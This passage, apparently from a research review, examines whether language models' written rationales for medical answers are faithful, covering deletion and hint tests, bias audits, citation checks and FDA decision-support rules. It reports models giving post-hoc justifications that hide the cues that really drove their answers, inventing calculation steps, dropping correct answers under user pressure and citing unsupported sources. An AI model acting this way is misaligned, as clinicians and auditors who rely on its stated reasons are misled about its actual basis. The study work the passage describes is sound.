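Three of the five removals changed the answer, so the CFS is 3/5, or 0.60. Bolla and colleagues call the two unused concepts "post-hoc rationalisations", meaning the model added them to justify an answer it had reached another way.

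Most rationales scored much lower than this one. The reported mean across all 900 combinations of model and question was 23.3%, so removing a cited concept usually left the answer unchanged. Each model also answered every question ten times with nothing removed. The third column of the table shows how often these repeated answers differed from the model's usual answer to that question.

| Model | Accuracy | Repeated answers that differed | CFS | CFS when correct | CFS when incorrect |
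|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 79% | 8% | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 72% | 17% | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 82% | 8% | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 83% | 9% | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| MedGemma-27B | 87% | 4% | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 55% | 27% | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

Correct answers had a lower average CFS than incorrect ones (0.212 against 0.398). Answers that a model gave more consistently also tended to score lower (correlation −0.47). On average, two models chose the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of cited concepts overlapped by only 8.8%.

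Bolla and colleagues suggest that a model can learn a shortcut that usually leads to the right answer, then write a plausible medical argument for that answer. On this view, accuracy, consistency and agreement between models are misleading signs of sound reasoning. They advise treating an explanation as a hypothesis about how the model reached its answer.

The models were also much weaker than the strongest now available. Five of the six have downloadable weights, several are small, and the only commercial one, GPT-4o mini, is a budget model.

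### When several findings each suffice

Removing a fact the model used does not always change its answer. Without the fever, the sepsis patient in the earlier example would still look septic to any competent doctor because of the fast breathing and low blood pressure. A doctor who truthfully cited the fever as a reason would therefore fail the deletion test.

Suppose a model gives each of five findings 2 points and diagnoses sepsis at 5 points or more. A patient with all five findings has 10 points. Removing any one leaves 8, so the diagnosis stands and a rationale that cites all five gets a CFS of 0. If the threshold were 9 points, removing any one would change the diagnosis, and the same rationale would get a CFS of 1. The model uses the findings in the same way in both cases, but the score differs because the patient's total is far above the first threshold and only just above the second.

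Language models don't literally add up points like this, but they too can have more evidence than they need, especially on easy questions. This could explain why correct answers scored low, since models tend to get a question right when many details support the same answer. It would also explain why MiniMax's mean CFS was 0.035 on the 102 questions that most models answered correctly but 0.382 on the 23 hardest. A shortcut followed by an invented justification would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show which explanation is correct.

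The same objection applies to the advice to be especially cautious about explanations based on symptoms. Removing a cited symptom changed the answer 19.2% of the time, compared with 31.8% for a cited anatomical finding. But patients in exam questions often have several symptoms of the same disease and perhaps only one telling anatomical abnormality, so the answer depends less on any one symptom.

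Bolla and colleagues acknowledge that deletion can leave redundant cues in place and suggest removing several concepts at once in future work. Testing every combination of five concepts would require 32 versions of each question, including the original, instead of six. Researchers could then average each concept's effect over all the combinations, as they do when calculating Shapley values for a risk score.

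An easier improvement would be to also delete details that the rationale did not cite. If removing a cited detail changed the answer 23% of the time and removing an uncited one changed it 5% of the time, the rationale would be a useful guide to what mattered, despite its low CFS. If both figures were 23%, the rationale would not help clinicians tell which details mattered.

### Answers that change on their own

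The scores can also be too high because language models choose their words partly at random, so asking the same question twice can produce different answers. When the question was unchanged, OpenBioLLM departed from its usual answer 27% of the time, and its CFS was 0.28. If the deletion test used the same randomness settings as the repeated questions, chance alone could account for nearly all of that score, more than half of GLM's and MiniMax's scores, and much less of the other models' scores.

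Random changes would also help explain why incorrect and inconsistent answers scored higher. When a model gives two diagnoses similar probabilities, it is more likely to get the question wrong and to change its answer when asked again. Deleting an irrelevant concept can then appear to have an effect. Re-asking the unedited question alongside each deletion would show how many of the changes were due to chance, but the study reports no such correction.

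The newborn's case may be an example. GPT-4o mini reworded the case three times and was supposed to keep all the clinical details, but its answer to one rewording changed from A to C. The case doesn't mention DiGeorge syndrome or hypoparathyroidism, which the model inferred, so it is unclear what the researchers removed to test them. If we count only the three concepts that appear in the case, the score falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

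Redundancy lowers the CFS and random changes raise it, so the 23.3% is not an estimate of the share of cited reasons that were genuine. It also doesn't mean that the models invented the other 76.7%.

The 8.8% overlap between models is also less striking than it sounds. The Jaccard index, which was used to measure it, divides the number of concepts two lists share by the number of distinct concepts on the two lists combined, so two lists of five with one concept in common overlap by 1/9, or 11%. When the researchers asked a single model the same question repeatedly, its own lists overlapped by only 3% to 14%. Lists from two different models would be unlikely to overlap much more than that.

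Part of the problem may be wording, since the study describes no step for merging synonyms. "Cardiac anomalies" and "overriding great vessel" might therefore count as two different concepts. In most of the models, the reasoning text was quite similar across attempts, with an average similarity of about 0.8 or higher, where 1 means identical. This would make sense if a model relied on much the same findings each time but named them differently.

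### Redacting the evidence from commercial models

Afolabi and colleagues ran a related test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using the same 100 questions as in the hint test. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers replaced one quotation at a time with the word "REDACTED" and asked the question again. Because the models select the quotations from the question itself, this test avoids the problem of removing concepts that were never in the case.

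Only about 10% of the redactions changed the answer. The models had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly, so most of these cases were probably easy for them and contained more evidence than they needed. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out that redacting one step can't distinguish an unnecessary step from one that repeats information elsewhere in the question. Afolabi and colleagues themselves say that single-step redaction gives a lower bound on causal influence.

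The researchers place more weight on a second result, the difference between the rescue rate (the share of redactions that turned an incorrect answer into a correct one) and the damage rate (the share that turned a correct answer into an incorrect one). The rescue rate was higher by 28 percentage points for ChatGPT (95% confidence interval 2 to 54), 16 points for Gemini and 4 points for Claude, although the differences for Gemini and Claude were not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that removing steps helped more often than it hurt, which would be unexpected if the models needed those steps.

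But the rates apply to groups of very different sizes. ChatGPT had answered 92 questions correctly and only 8 incorrectly. Calculations from the published figures suggest that redaction made about 5% of its correct answers wrong and about 33% of its wrong answers correct, equivalent to losing between four and five correct answers and gaining between two and three. Overall accuracy therefore fell after redaction, by 2 percentage points for ChatGPT, 1 for Claude and 5 for Gemini. A model is also likely to have low confidence on the few questions it gets wrong, and might answer some of them correctly on a second attempt with nothing redacted.

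In the same study, five physicians and ten lay people rated the models' answers to 30 medical questions from an online forum. The physicians rated ChatGPT's answers highest for accuracy and completeness, while the lay people rated all three models about equally well. The physicians also judged the answers' logical consistency, but a logical argument may have had no influence on the model's answer, so ratings like these measure a rationale's plausibility rather than its faithfulness.

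Of the study's four experiments, the one with hints provides the strongest evidence of unfaithful rationales. The redactions mainly show that the models usually did not depend on any one quotation.

### Can incomplete reasoning still be informative?

Barez and colleagues insist on testing a chain of thought partly because language models process information along many paths at once, but a written argument can follow only one. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough, memorized estimate with a separate calculation. When asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the last digits and carrying the one.

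Sometimes the written steps are false. In another of Lindsey's examples, a trigonometry problem came with a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that included an invented value of 0.8 and ended at 4. The researchers traced the model's internal activity and found that it had worked backward from the hint. None of the medical tests examined a model's internal activity, so none could detect an invented step this directly.

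Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. Each step must matter to the conclusion, the conclusion must depend on the steps, the text must include every critical cause, and the steps should follow sound standards of reasoning. Planting a cue mainly tests whether the text is complete, while deleting a cited fact tests whether that fact mattered. A rationale could pass one test and fail the other, which is a good reason not to reduce faithfulness to a single score.

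In the main reply, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that a rationale that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any short account of a complicated calculation must leave things out. They gave three small open models general-knowledge questions with planted hints, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the rationales did not mention it, much as in earlier studies.

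Zaman and Srivastava then tested whether these failed rationales had affected the answers. When they replaced the entire reasoning text with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% in one. They also took the reasoning a model had written after seeing a hint and attached it to the original question, without the hint:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer, given reasoning written with the hint) − P(hinted answer, given reasoning written without it)

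For the professor's hint, this effect was above zero for every model and question set, so the reasoning helped push the model toward the hinted answer even when it didn't mention the hint.

This is good evidence that the text can influence the answer, but a reader also needs to know what influenced the text. Suppose a referral note suggests pneumonia, and the model writes an argument that emphasizes the cough and plays down the heart failure. The argument may well have produced the diagnosis, but the doctor wouldn't know that the note had shaped the argument.

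Their other main result is less convincing. Zaman and Srivastava generated 128 rationales for each question and used them to estimate the chance that at least one rationale in 16 attempts would mention the professor. The chance was nearly 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. They take this as a sign that single rationales are merely incomplete. But a hint mentioned in only 13% of rationales would have an 89% chance of appearing at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a clinician normally sees one rationale. For cues hidden in the formatting of the question, extra attempts barely raised the chance of a mention in the small models.

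The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that every chain of thought is faithful, and they recommend using several tests together. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be useful, and that a model may need the steps to reach an answer on difficult problems. They mention a model that copies a diagnosis from similar cases in its training data but justifies it with textbook knowledge. A doctor could still check that justification against the patient, but would learn nothing from it about how the model reached the diagnosis.

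How complete the text needs to be also depends on its purpose. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organizations, recommends reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, while acknowledging that this will miss some cases. A safety team that reads thousands of transcripts can benefit even if only some of them reveal a problem, but a doctor needs to know what drove the advice for a particular patient.

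Newer models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) and the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The text they do write may therefore reveal less about how they reached their answers.

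## Whether an unfaithful rationale is a separate danger

An unfaithful rationale can harm patients only by changing what someone does, whether that is the clinician reading the advice or an auditor or investigator who reads the rationale later. Wrong advice does harm by itself, so the fair comparison is between a faithful and an unfaithful rationale for the same advice.

### Four cases

Suppose a breathless patient arrives with a referral note in which a family doctor suggests pneumonia. A language model processes the note and the chart and outputs a diagnosis of pneumonia.

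| | Faithful rationale | Unfaithful rationale |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice right:** the patient has pneumonia | The fever and X-ray drove the diagnosis, and the rationale cites them | The referral note drove the diagnosis, but the rationale cites the fever and X-ray |
| **Advice wrong:** the patient has a blood clot in the lung | The referral note drove the diagnosis, and the rationale cites the note | The referral note drove the diagnosis, but the rationale cites a cough and mild fever |

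When the advice is right, an unfaithful rationale doesn't harm the current patient. But the doctor may conclude from it that the model is good at weighing X-ray evidence, and trust it too much with a later patient.

When the advice is wrong, an unfaithful rationale adds harm if the doctor accepts the diagnosis because it seems to rest on a cough and fever, but would have rejected it knowing that the tool had copied it from the note.

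Revealing the real reason can also lead doctors to reject correct advice. Suppose the note determines the tool's answer in 200 cases, the answer is right in 160 of them, and citing the note makes doctors 30 percentage points less likely to follow the advice. If doctors deciding alone are right 70% of the time when the advice is right and 50% when it is wrong, as in the earlier example, citing the note prevents 6 errors (40 × 0.3 × 0.5) but causes about 14 (160 × 0.3 × 0.3). At these rates, if all errors do equal harm, citing the note helps only when less than 62.5% of the answers it determines are right.

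An unfaithful rationale does not always lower average accuracy. It is most dangerous when the cue it hides is unreliable, or when a clinician would refuse to use that cue however often it was right.

### Race, income and other patient details

Race is a cue of the second kind in most decisions. In 2025, Mahmud Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, each with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for high-income patients, according to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025). UCSF CODEX's *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias* reports that they were more likely to recommend urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health evaluations for patients labeled as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*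 adds that they recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for some LGBTQIA+ groups as for other patients.

A newer, narrower study found much less. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested 17 models on pain cases, changing only the patient's race and sex or a name that suggested them. None of the 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple testing across the whole study. In the 50 cases written by clinicians, pain ratings differed by at most 0.17 points out of 10. The opioid results were less precise, with differences of up to about 10 percentage points. The few differences that were significant within a single model favored Black patients.

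The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Omar's team also varied income, housing and sexuality, and asked about triage and mental health as well as treatment. Young and Matthews cite another audit in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history changed patients' triage priority in harmful ways, but race, language and insurance did not.

Random variation can also look like bias. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) added descriptions such as "a 45-year-old Black male" to exam questions, and 20.3% of six models' answers changed. Some of the additions made no sense, such as one in which a 45-year-old white male "presents with a 25-year-old woman". The researchers had also given the same models unedited questions repeatedly, and about 12% of answers differed from the model's usual one. At that rate, two answers to the same unedited question would disagree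 at least 12% of the time and possibly more than 20%, so chance could explain most or all of the changes.

*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) raises a similar doubt. For one small model, labeling the patient as White changed 4.8% of triage ratings and labeling the patient as Black changed 4.3%, so adding a label may have mattered more than which race it named. Omar's results are harder to dismiss as chance because one group was consistently sent for more scans and another for more psychiatric assessments.

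These studies mostly show whether a cue changed the advice, not whether the rationale hid the cue's influence. Gillani and Baig (2026), in *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?*, measured both. They had seven models choose among five invented family doctors and explain the choice in one or two sentences. They randomly varied each doctor's rating, fee, name and other details.

Doctors with female names were chosen 2.5 percentage points more often than those with male names, and doctors with Hispanic names 2.8 points more often than those with White names. Yet gender and ethnicity each appeared in at most 0.03% of the stated reasons. If gender alone decides even a few choices in every hundred, it should appear about that often in faithful reasons.

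The study used small or inexpensive models, and choosing a doctor is not a clinical decision. Different names from the same group also had different effects, so familiarity with particular names may explain part of the result. But the study shows that a cue can influence thousands of choices and almost never appear in the reasons the models give.

It is uncertain how often this happens in diagnosis. In the exam questions that Matton and colleagues used, demographic details tended to affect the answers only slightly, while clinical tests affected them more.

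### A diagnosis suggested in the referral note

The evidence that suggestions change a model's advice is stronger. *Cross-modal bias in medical vision-language models* describes EchoBench, a test in which a user insists on a wrong answer about a medical image. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best commercial model in the test, abandoned a correct answer in 46% of trials, and GPT-4.1 did so in 59%. Users who presented themselves as senior physicians had the most influence. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different now.

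Patients' questions can have a similar effect. In *MedRedFlag* (2026), physicians reviewed models' answers to real health questions. When a question assumed a diagnosis such as lymphoma, the models tended to discuss that diagnosis without first exploring the patient's other symptoms. Even when GPT-5 corrected a false assumption, the correction could be easy to miss. In 3 of 10 such responses, the correction took up 5% of the text or less.

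A doctor who types a suggestion into a chat knows that it is part of the model's input, but a suggestion in a referral note is easier to overlook. The rationale may not mention it, as the hint experiment by Afolabi and colleagues showed. Claude was the only model in that experiment that often mentioned wrong hints, but it followed them about as often as the others did. Mentioning a hint could still have warned a doctor.

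If the rationale hides the suggestion, the doctor can mistake a copied opinion for a second opinion. Suppose the family doctor's suggested diagnosis is right 70% of the time. If an independent tool that is right 80% of the time reaches the same diagnosis, and there are only two possibilities, the probability rises to 90%:

odds = (0.7 / 0.3) × (0.8 / 0.2) = 9.3, or a probability of 90%

If the tool copied the note, its agreement adds no evidence, and the note's diagnosis is still 70% likely to be right. A hospital doctor who thinks it is 90% likely might cancel the scan that would have found the blood clot. A tool that gave only a diagnosis could cause the same mistake, but a list of symptoms makes it seem much more likely that the model assessed the patient independently.

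### Citations that do not support the text

Citations can also misrepresent the basis for advice. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 800 medical questions with a system called SourceCheckup. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. GPT-4o with web search did better, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half its responses were not fully supported.

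Newer systems often retrieve documents before writing an answer. This helps, but *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* warns that the answers can still contain false statements and that tracing each statement to its source remains difficult.

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates three questions about a citation: whether the source exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether it is adequate for the decision. Doctors may skip the second question. In interviews for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, American and Dutch doctors described checking whether a model's sources were reliable and what methods the sources used. The references gave them a sense of security. A doctor who checks only that the source is a respected journal would not notice when a real article doesn't support the claim.

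An unsupported citation is still easier to detect than a hidden cue, because the doctor can open the source. Half of GPT-4o's responses with web search contained unsupported statements. If all responses were about the same length, around 60% of the statements in that half were unsupported. Checking two statements in a faulty response would then reveal the problem more than 80% of the time.

A written explanation may make people less likely to check the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports a user experiment, outside clinical practice, in which participants were less likely to click on a source when the answer came with an explanation, although the difference was only marginally significant.

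### Audits, investigations and unusual patients

An unfaithful rationale can harm future patients even if the clinician ignores it. After an injury, an investigator might read that the model diagnosed pneumonia from a cough and fever, when it actually relied on referral notes. The developer could then adjust how the model handles those symptoms and leave its reliance on the notes unchanged. Without a rationale, the investigator would at least know that the cause was still unknown.

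Investigators can avoid this mistake by rerunning the case without the note several times, to allow for random variation. That requires a record of the exact model version, prompt and settings. Gillani and Baig similarly conclude that auditors have to test what a model does, because reading its reasons would have revealed none of the demographic effects they found. Comparing reasons across matched cases can still be informative. *MEDEQUALQA* (2025), for example, changes only the patient's pronouns and measures how far both the answer and the reasoning shift.

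Another concern is that an unfaithful rationale could hide a model's failures on unusual patients. Bolla and colleagues compare a model to a medical student who has memorized that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will often be right, but not when the diagnosis depends on a subtle sign on the heart tracing. If the student always wrote a careful account of the tracing, a supervisor would have little reason to expect that failure.

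There is some evidence that models use shortcuts of this kind. Afolabi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Bedi and colleagues replaced the correct option in medical exam questions with "None of the Other Answers", and every model's accuracy fell substantially. The models may have recognized familiar answers instead of working through the cases, but they may also tend to avoid "none of the above" options. No one seems to have tested whether unfaithful rationales lead clinicians to trust a model more on unusual patients, so this part of the argument is still a hypothesis.

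### Is a true reason useful anyway?

A clinician can check a stated reason against the chart whether or not the model used it. If the rationale for a warning is that the patient takes warfarin and the proposed antibiotic increases its effect, the clinician needs to know only whether both statements are true, because how the model arrived at the warning makes no difference to the patient.

An unfaithful rationale can still contain useful signs of error. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. They could notice the contradiction without knowing how the model worked.

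This objection is right about advice that one or two facts can justify, such as a warning about a drug interaction. It is weaker for a diagnosis that depends on many findings, because every statement in the rationale can be true while the selection of findings is misleading. The patient with the blood clot does have a cough and a mild fever, but a rationale written to support pneumonia may leave out the swollen leg. The doctor will notice the omission only by assessing the patient independently.

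A faithful rationale can also omit the leg, if the model never used it. But it would cite the referral note, which would give the doctor a reason to look further. Doctors may not check the reasons carefully in either case. In the experiment by Spitzer's team, radiologists accepted correct diagnoses about as often when the reasoning was faulty as when it was sound.

### Are doctors and heat maps any better?

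Doctors' accounts of their own reasoning are not always faithful either. Young and Matthews cite a study of emergency patients with similar pain scores, in which 45% of women received an opioid, compared with 56% of men. Probably few charts gave the patient's sex as the reason. They also cite an experiment in which half of the White medical students and residents held false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people. Participants with these beliefs rated a Black patient's pain lower.

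Such influences may be greatest where the medical evidence leaves room for judgment. *Deciphering the influence of demographic factors on the treatment of pediatric patients* (2025) found wider demographic gaps in emergency care where clinicians had more discretion, for example when a child's vital signs were normal.

Jiang and colleagues point out that tools for grading medical trainees usually treat a written explanation as a meaningful account of the trainee's reasoning. They argue that this assumption was already questionable before anyone applied it to language models. But their evidence is that graders agreed only moderately about the quality of trainees' notes, which doesn't show whether the notes reflected the trainees' actual reasoning.

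The comparison with doctors is fair, and it shows that a model is not unsafe simply because its reasons may be reconstructed. But scale is an important difference. A doctor's bad habit affects that doctor's patients, and colleagues may notice the unusual decisions. A model can repeat one error in hundreds of hospitals, where it will look like normal practice. Young and Matthews warn that a model could spread a bias without the variation between clinicians that helps people notice it.

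Scale also makes a model easier to test. A tester can show a model the same patient a thousand times with only the race changed, which no one can do with a doctor. Young and Matthews analyzed 58,080 responses, and the commercial services they used cost less than $15. Once a developer finds a fault, it can correct the model everywhere it is used. But an audit can find only the cues that someone thought to vary, and a faithful rationale might reveal one that no one had suspected.

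Heat maps can be unfaithful too. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* recommends methods that highlight influential inputs as a more reliable guide than a chain of thought. But *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tested ways of training image models to ignore misleading shortcuts and found that some made the heat maps look more plausible without consistently making them more faithful. One made the model less dependent on the shortcut but its heat maps less faithful.

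A heat map can look obviously wrong, like the maps in Jabbour's experiment that highlighted bones as the reason for pneumonia, whereas an unfaithful paragraph usually looks as sensible as a faithful one. However, those heat maps did little, if anything, to reduce the harm from the biased model. If clinicians ignore evidence that a model is using the wrong cue, an unfaithful rationale that hides this evidence may add little harm at the bedside. The rationale could still mislead auditors, who have more time to examine it.

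### The missing experiment

No published trial appears to have varied whether a rationale was faithful while keeping it equally plausible. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) comes close, but it varied whether the reasoning was correct and how confident it sounded. Varying correctness doesn't test faithfulness, because a rationale can be correct without reflecting how the tool reached its answer, or can accurately report mistaken reasoning.

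A clinician who sees a rationale once will respond to the same wording in the same way whether or not it is faithful. Faithfulness can therefore matter only over a series of cases, as clinicians learn when to trust the tool. An experiment could randomly assign clinicians to two groups that see the same patients and the same advice. One group would see rationales naming the inputs that drove each answer, while the other would see rationales naming different findings that were also true of the patient.

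*Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) notes that researchers need human judgment to assess plausibility, but not faithfulness. They would therefore find which inputs mattered by changing them and rerunning the model, and have a separate panel of clinicians rate how convincing each rationale was. The two groups could then receive equally convincing rationales of similar length.

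Participants would learn the correct diagnosis after each of the early cases. The later cases would include patients for whom the model's usual cue was misleading. Researchers would compare how often each group followed correct and wrong advice. They would also ask participants to predict how the advice would change if one detail of the case were different, which clinicians who had seen faithful rationales should do better. The experiment would need about 390 decisions on wrong advice in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in adherence to that advice from 60% to 50%, and more if each clinician made several of the decisions.

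This design would work for a cue such as age, which can sound like a reasonable basis for a diagnosis, but not for race or a copied referral note, because clinicians would find a rationale that disclosed those cues less convincing. For those cues, a simpler trial could keep the advice the same and randomize whether the screen shows that the tool used the cue. The trial would have to include both correct and wrong advice, since disclosure might lead clinicians to reject both.

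## What regulators require tools to show

In the United States, showing clinicians the basis for a tool's advice can determine whether the FDA regulates the tool. The agency reviews most medical devices that carry more than a low risk before companies can sell them. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some software for health professionals from the legal definition of a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the FDA interprets the four conditions for this exemption. This guidance is not binding, so developers can satisfy the statute in other ways.

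### The four conditions

To be exempt, a tool must meet all of these conditions:

1. It does not process or analyze a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern of repeated measurements.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives or supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

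An image classifier fails the first condition, so it remains a device however well its heat map explains the result. Software that analyzes repeated measurements can fail it too. The FDA treats a single blood glucose result as medical information, but it treats continuous glucose monitor readings and hourly pulse and oxygen readings as patterns. The agency acknowledges a continuum between the two, so developers of a score that updates through the day may not know whether their software analyzes a pattern.

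Under the third condition, the tool has to inform the professional's judgment without replacing it. The FDA takes this to exclude software that issues a specific diagnosis or treatment directive. But when only one option is clinically appropriate, the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends just that option. For example, a tool may suggest one antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics. The law does not exempt such a tool, so the FDA could decide to enforce the rules against it without an act of Congress.

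With this allowance, developers don't have to add weaker alternatives to a good recommendation. That is probably sensible, given how little GPT-4's list of five diagnoses helped the radiologists in the experiment by Spitzer's team.

### What clinicians must be able to review

For the fourth condition, independent review, the FDA recommends that developers disclose:

- the tool's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for
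- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they matter and how good the data must be
- how it works in general, what data the developers relied on, and the results of the studies that validated it
- relevant facts about the individual patient, including what is unknown, such as missing or corrupted values.

The list covers both the reason for the advice about a particular patient and the evidence that the tool works in general. Only the patient-specific information has to appear in the tool's output. The rest can go in the labeling, which a busy nurse may never open. The FDA does ask developers to put the most relevant information first and avoid overloading the reader.

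Two of the agency's examples show how it applies the condition. One tool suggests treatments for end-stage kidney disease, and the other suggests what to do after a routine mammogram. The mammogram tool meets the first condition because it uses the radiologist's written report rather than the image.

| What the FDA considers | Kidney treatment tool | Mammogram follow-up tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, users and patients | Clearly identified; not urgent | Clearly identified; not urgent |
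| Inputs | Clearly identified, with requirements for data quality | Clinicians can't tell what it uses from the record or the radiologist's report |
| Method and testing | Plain description; names the guidelines it applies, which describe the studies behind them | Trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, but no details on breast density, ethnicity or whether the validation data were independent |
| This patient | Shows how the patient's data match the guidelines, and whether any data are missing | Gives recommendations without the key variables that influenced them |
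| Result | Exempt | Device |

The mammogram tool fails only on disclosure, so its developer could fix every failing by publishing more about the same model, without improving its advice. The example doesn't give either tool's accuracy.

The FDA can be demanding about disclosure. In another of its examples, a tool ranks depression treatments by their results in past studies and shows clinicians which facts about the patient it uses. The FDA still considers it a device, partly because it does not provide the full study reports or identify those that best match the patient.

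### Urgent decisions

The FDA treats software that supports urgent decisions as a medical device, whatever reasoning it displays. The agency considers professionals unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice when a decision is urgent. It also says that automation bias increases in such situations, citing a 2004 aeronautics conference paper. Its examples of devices include software that detects sepsis from a patient's record and alerts staff.

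*5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA used to treat urgency as part of the third condition and now treats it as part of the fourth. The effect on developers is much the same, and they still have no definition of "time-critical". The FDA's examples give some idea of which tools it will regulate. It does not intend to regulate a tool that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same tool if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours.

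Enforcement seems to have lagged behind this policy. Hundreds of hospitals were already using Epic's second sepsis model when Bayesian Health announced the first FDA clearance for a continuous AI sepsis monitor. If that clearance was the first, those hospitals were apparently using uncleared software of a kind the FDA regards as a device.

Excluding urgent uses is reasonable, because a rationale can't protect anyone if clinicians have no time to read it. But having enough time doesn't ensure that clinicians will review the advice well. Most participants in the experiments described earlier faced no emergency, and many still followed wrong advice.

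### What the exemption rewards

Showing the basis for a tool's recommendations can spare a company from having to prove to the FDA that the tool works. Suppose two companies sell software that recommends treatment for chronic back pain. One tool is right for 90% of patients but gives no reasons. The other is right for 70%, shows how each patient's record led to the recommendation, and honestly describes its validation study. If both meet the other conditions for exemption, only the more accurate tool is a device, because it gives no reasons and the FDA's guidance sets no minimum accuracy for exempt software.

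Under the statute, the developer also has to intend that clinicians can review the software's advice, whether or not they actually do so or catch more errors as a result. The FDA's only request for evidence on this point is that "developers may need to perform usability testing" in some cases. Such a test might show that doctors can find and understand the list of inputs, but it would not show that they reject more wrong advice. None of the experiments with risk scores and heat maps compared earlier found that a rationale significantly reduced the harm from wrong advice.

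There is still a good case for an exemption. A doctor can check software that applies a published guideline against the guideline. Reviewing every such tool and every update would be expensive and could delay corrections. The exemption also excludes tools that analyze images or support urgent decisions, which keeps many of the riskier tools under FDA control. If an exempt tool proves dangerous, the health secretary can bring it back under the device rules after public comment. The disclosures also include some of what the Toronto doctors wanted, such as whether data are missing.

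These arguments are most convincing for tools like the one for kidney disease, and weaker for a statistical model whose calculations no clinician could repeat. The FDA does not limit the exemption to simple rules, and includes AI among the methods a developer might describe. With an AI tool, a clinician can check the inputs and read about the validation study, but has to trust that the model combined the inputs correctly for a particular patient.

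### Does a language model's rationale count as the basis?

The FDA's guidance never mentions language models, and Covington lists AI among the subjects the guidance leaves out. Whether a model's written rationale can meet the fourth condition depends on what "the basis" for a recommendation means. It could mean the medical grounds that justify the recommendation or the factors that led the software to make it.

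When software applies a guideline, the reasons it gives are the ones that produced its recommendation. The stated and actual reasons differ when a language model copies its diagnosis from a referral note but cites the patient's fever and X-ray.

The FDA's examples offer some support for both readings. The kidney tool is exempt because it shows how the patient matches published criteria, which a doctor can check without knowing anything about the software. The mammogram tool is not exempt, partly because it doesn't disclose the key variables that influenced its recommendations. The agency also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. If a tool can lose the exemption for not naming the variables that influenced it, a tool that names the wrong ones should lose it too.

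The second reading seems closer to the condition's purpose, except for simple advice such as a drug-interaction warning. A doctor who reviews a justification written after the fact has not reviewed what the advice was based on.

Barez and colleagues would not accept a chain of thought as an explanation unless someone had tested whether the stated factors caused the answer. The FDA does not ask developers to run such a test in its guidance, so a company could sincerely believe that its model's rationales disclose the basis for its advice when they don't.

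A language model may have trouble qualifying for other reasons too. The FDA asks developers to describe their data well enough for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients, which is difficult for a general-purpose model trained on a large part of the internet. The agency's allowance for single recommendations also doesn't cover a tool that summarizes a radiologist's findings and suggests a diagnosis using information that no one can trace to "well-understood and accepted sources". A model that answers from what it learned in training could fail this sourcing requirement even if its rationale were faithful. A model that retrieves and quotes a current guideline has a better chance, provided the guideline supports what the model writes.

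The FDA is considering how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, the type of AI that includes language models. In an August 2026 discussion paper, it asked for views on assessing risk, evaluating products before sale and monitoring them afterward (FDA, 2026). It received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, a report by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

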